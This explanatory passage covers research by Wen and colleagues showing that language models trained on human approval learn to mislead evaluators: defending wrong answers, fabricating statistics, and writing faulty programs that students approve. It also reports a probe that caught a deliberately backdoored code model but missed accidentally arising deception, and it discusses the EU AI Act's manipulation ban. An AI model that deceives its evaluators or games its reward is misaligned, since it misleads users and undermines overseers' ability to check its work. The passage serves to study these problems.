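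The garage's explanation passes this test, because the software wouldn't recommend a new part if the old one weren't worn. The test shows whether the stated reason affects the decision, but it can't reveal a second reason, such as profit, unless someone thinks to vary that too.

It is also the wrong test for the arguments that Wen and colleagues studied, which were about the content of a passage, not how the model had chosen its answer. If a model had really based a wrong answer on the sentence it quoted, changing that sentence would change the answer, but the original answer would still have been wrong.

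### Training on something other than approval

If rewarding approval produces misleading explanations, one remedy is to reward correct answers instead. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than training itself.

It needs correct answers, though. For the passages, these came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and for the programs, from an average of 34 careful tests per problem. Nobody has a similar source of answers for most of the questions people ask a language model, such as whether to accept a job or what a contract implies.

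Better ratings may not be enough either. The reward in the first row of the table came from a program trained on judgments by people who had no time limit, yet approval of wrong answers still rose from 41% to 65%. The program only approximated those people's judgments, and the model may have learned to exploit its errors.

A correct answer can come with a misleading explanation. Rewarding a model only for its answers does not encourage honest explanations of how it reached them.

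### Checking by someone else

Independent checks help when the checker has information or time that the listener doesn't. The full set of tests caught faulty programs that the students had approved. In Dave's case, a second camera would be enough. A second person with the same explanation and the same few minutes adds little, because they are likely to miss the same things. In each of Wen and colleagues' experiments, more than 70% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the models' training, so the effect was widespread.

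The students were wrong more often about programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests.

A checker might also look inside a language model with a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity to detect some property of its output. Earlier researchers used one to catch a model they had deliberately trained to write faulty code in response to a secret signal. The probe scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model's faulty programs, and it did little better than chance. A probe that detects deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss deception that arises by accident in ordinary training.

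### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if a technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

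Because of the words "or the effect", a company can't escape the ban merely by showing that it didn't aim to distort anyone's behaviour. But the techniques themselves have to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear how well that describes a model that gradually began fabricating statistics because readers approved of them.

The ban requires significant harm, which leaves out most of the cases above. The garage customer loses £250 and Dave is misinformed about a door. Neither case would obviously qualify, even if the same software misled thousands of customers and each lost the same amount. Someone also has to discover the abuse, and a customer who never learns that there was a cheaper part has no reason to complain.
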